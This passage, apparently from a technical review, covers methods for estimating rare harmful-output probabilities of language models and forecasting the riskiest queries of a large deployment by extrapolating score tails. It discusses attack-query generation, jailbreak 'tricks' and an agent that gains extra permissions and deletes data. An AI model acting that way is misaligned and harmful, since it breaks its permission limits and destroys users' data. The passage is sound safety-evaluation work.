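Noise in the reference values limits how reliably methods can be ranked on the rarest targets. A target with probability 10^−9 produces about four hits in 2^32 inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%. The benchmark also admits a token only if its observed rate is at least 10^−9, so some rarer tokens get in by chance, and an accurate estimate for them will look too low. This favours methods that overestimate, such as QLD. Splitting nevertheless had the lower loss at α = 1.5 among the rarest targets on all three models. For targets with at least 2,000 reference hits (p above about 5 × 10^−7), QLD did better on the two larger models.

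### Large models and open-ended behaviour

The benchmark covers only one-token outputs from models with at most four layers, on inputs unlike real queries. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. For more complex behaviours, they suggest asking a judge model whether the output contains, say, buggy code, and treating its "YES" as the target token, but they don't test this. QLD and splitting on activations would also need changes, because both use the activations before a single token, whereas a harmful answer depends on many tokens in sequence.

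For sampled text, Yang and colleagues have verified estimates of probabilities as low as 10^−9. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event common, then reweight the copy's outputs. In their main tests, they estimated the probability that a chosen token would appear anywhere in the output, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation for training.

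Yang and colleagues chose these events because their true probabilities are easy to obtain by reading the token's probability at every step, as described in the section on log-probabilities. An evaluator interested in such an event could do the same and wouldn't need a retrained model. The probability of a harmful meaning can't be read this way, so the retraining method would need a substitute signal to train on. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, the researchers suggest rewarding the delete command alone. In their preliminary tests, errors grew as the substitute became less like the real event.

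As with a steered model, a search that returns an estimate of zero gives no upper bound on the true probability, and a tiny estimate from fitted activations may reflect the assumed shape of the distribution's tails. Direct sampling gives only a weak upper bound. If 65,536 random inputs produce no hits, the bound is about 0.000046 at 95% confidence, which is 46,000 times the smallest probability in the benchmark.

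## Forecasting the worst queries of a large deployment from small samples

An evaluator who has measured p for 1,000 queries may have to judge a deployment that will receive a billion others, some riskier than any tested. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among those unseen queries by extrapolating from the riskiest ones tested.

### Extending a line

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m evaluation queries and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p).
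2. Sort the scores. For the ith highest, estimate the *survival*, S, which is the share of all possible queries that score at least as high, as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × s + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Set S to 1/n, where n is the deployment size, and solve for the score. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

The double logarithm maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so no forecast of p can exceed 1. Jones and colleagues don't state how they estimate survival, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred the formula i/(m + 1) from one of the published graphs.

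Writing Q for the score that one query in n exceeds, the fourth step is

ln(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues misprint the last expression with −b in place of +b. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line, with p = 0.001 for the riskiest query and p = 0.0001 for the tenth. Then a is −8.004 and b is −22.378. For 100,000 queries, Q is −1.357 and the forecast is p = 0.021, whereas the misprinted formula gives p = 0.99.

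| Deployment size | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 |
| 1 million | 0.054 |
| 10 million | 0.11 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by about three-quarters.

The same line gives several measures of deployment risk. One is the worst-query probability in the table. Another is the share of queries with p above a threshold, found by putting the threshold's score into the line. About one query in 6.6 million would have p above 0.1, and about one in 98 billion would have p above 0.5.

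The third measure is the chance of any hit when each of the n queries gets one output:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that a deployment produces at least one hit by simulating deployments. They draw p from the evaluation results for most queries and from the fitted line for the riskiest 1 in m. In the example, the riskiest 1,000 of 100,000 queries would produce 0.54 hits on average, which alone gives a 42% chance of at least one. A deployment can therefore be likely to produce a hit even if no single query has p much above 2%.

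Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. For one family, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the survival is close to a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that scores should belong to this family because trying more queries resembles training a model for longer, and training losses follow similar curves. Because this is an argument by analogy, the main evidence for the method is its results.

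### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000. They sent the previously described queries about dangerous substances to two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

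| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query probability of one harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a keyword probability above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any hit, for one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line also made fewer dangerous errors, underestimating the worst-query probability of the harmful sentence in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal method's, because typical queries dominate the log-normal fit regardless of sample size.

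An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Jones and colleagues also report a better-known figure of 86% within a factor of ten, but it covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The errors in the last row are small partly because large probabilities can't be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On questions where no evaluated system prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the average absolute error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged the probability over ten questions or took the lowest of the ten, the log-normal method had the lower absolute error, 0.06 compared with 0.07 for the line.

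Some decisions only require comparing forecasts. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, one of which was better but 10 to 100 times as expensive. The forecasts picked the model that would find the riskier query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that more often did so. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

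### When p comes from counting hits

Most of these experiments used log-probabilities. An evaluator who samples outputs instead will find no hits on some queries. Each of those queries gets a score of minus infinity, and just one leaves the log-normal method without a finite mean to fit. Fitting the line requires hits only on the ten highest-scoring queries, but even that can take many samples. In the worked example, the ten riskiest queries would produce an average total of 0.3 hits at 100 outputs per query, and 1.5 at 500.

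Estimating the tenth query's probability (p = 0.0001) to within a factor of two takes about 80,000 outputs. Sampling that many for all 1,000 queries would cost about $6,700 at the earlier price of $84 per million outputs. To cut the cost, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on unpromising queries and using importance sampling.

They tested the line on sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the staged schedule and keyword check described earlier. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast deployments of 1,000 to 10,000. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, with no explanation for the difference. The average log error is 0.17 in both, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment's worst query would match the evaluation's worst gave an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47, so the line did better whichever absolute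 error is correct.

The most useful result is that the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where some deployment query had p above 0.5 but every evaluation query had p below it. The paper doesn't report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when every deployment query stayed below it, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Sampling also distorts the slope when p is small. With 100 outputs per query, estimates of p can only be multiples of 0.01. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries that all have p = 0.01, the ten highest counts are typically three fives and seven fours. Fitting a line to this chance variation gives a forecast of 0.105 for the worst-query probability among 100,000 queries, ten times the true value. With 10,000 outputs per query, the forecast is about 0.015. If the ten highest counts are all equal, there is no slope to fit.

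A test against held-out queries can miss this error, because the held-out estimates contain the same kind of sampling noise. In the example, the forecast for 10,000 queries is 0.078. If the evaluator also samples those queries 100 times each, the highest observed rate will usually be 0.06 or 0.07, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true value is 0.01. Jones and colleagues calculated their "actual" values from sampled counts too, but the effect was probably small because many of the highest probabilities in their test were large. At p = 0.5, 100 outputs give a standard error of 0.05, a tenth of p.

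### Why a forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum ran the main later test. They took real user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They read these probabilities directly from the models, so noisy hit counts can't explain the errors.

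They divide the forecast error into three main parts. The first is noise from fitting only ten points, which makes forecasts too high on average even when the tail is straight. The riskiest of 1,000 queries is assigned a survival of 1/1,001, but its true survival is about 1.8 times smaller on average, when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line therefore overstates how common high scores are. If the line in the worked example were the true tail, forecasts for 100,000 queries would average about 0.05, while the highest p would average about 0.027 (both averaged as scores). The bias grows as the line is extrapolated further, and it may help explain why the original forecasts tended to be too high. Other estimates of survival can remove the bias, but not the random variation.

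Curvature in the tail also causes forecast errors. The forecast is too high if the tail thins out faster than a straight line, and too low if it thins out more slowly. Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel family, but their tail is still curved at practical sample sizes. A line through their one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, when the true figure is 4.3.

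Ten points are too few to show such curvature. Statisticians describe it with a tail index, which is 0 for a straight tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one that ends at a fixed maximum. By the usual formula, an index estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3. In the worked example, the straight line gives a one-in-100,000 value of p of 0.021. If the tail instead had an index of 0.3 from the riskiest evaluation query onwards, that value would be 0.14, and with an index of −0.3 it would be 0.006.

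Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that small samples can easily give misleading tail estimates. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in tail index between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model.

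The third part comes from rare kinds of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. About 90% of evaluation sets of 1,000 queries will contain no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A forecast from one of those sets describes only the ordinary queries, and fitting a better curve cannot correct it because the data contain no examples of the trick.

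The size of the evaluation set may therefore affect whether forecasts are too high or too low. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast a similar offensive-word score for one small model on 50,000 prompts, and the forecasts were slightly too high on average.

One proposed remedy is to train the model until its tail is easier to forecast. The training repeatedly splits a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3. The training set has to contain the rare kinds of query, so a developer can't use this method to prepare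 for kinds that nobody has collected.

### Forecasting without a curve

Angell and colleagues make a simpler forecast from their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They put a random 30% into an evaluation set and the other 70% into a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p no higher than a threshold τ, then

chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n.

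The forecasts closely matched the results for the deployment set at different thresholds. The paper presents the method as an application of extreme value theory, but according to its appendix, the calculation uses only the observed distribution and doesn't fit a tail.

Such a forecast gives zero probability to a query worse than any in the evaluation set. If one of about 2,300 evaluation queries has p above 0.5, the forecast chance that 5,000 new queries include another is 88%. If none has p above 0.5, F is 1 and the forecast chance is zero for any number of new queries. Yet a worse query is likely to appear. If 30% of queries are randomly assigned to the evaluation set and the rest to the deployment set, the riskiest query has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set.

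The test was also easier than forecasting for a real deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the random split put at least one rewording of nearly every request in the evaluation set, so the test covered new wordings of known requests. Keeping all the rewordings of a request on the same side of the split would have tested forecasts for new requests.

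### What has to stay the same

Both methods assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generator, so their forecast errors don't include the effect of changes in who uses the model or what they ask. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as deployment queries arrive.

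Forecasts are also riskier the further they extrapolate. The longest forecast in the worst-query tests was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because the line only has to continue a little further on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, over which the line is much more likely to curve and the deployment is much more likely to include kinds of query that the evaluation missed. An evaluator can at least check the line within the available data by fitting it to 100 of 1,000 queries and forecasting the worst of the other 900. Repeating this with different random splits shows how much the forecast depends on which queries were used in the fit.

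Finally, the forecasts assume that users don't change their queries in response to the model's answers. Real attackers reword requests that fail and reuse those that work. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries has a forecast p of 0.021, so sending it once would probably produce no hit. But a user who noticed that it sometimes worked would have about a 96% chance of at least one hit by sending it 150 times.
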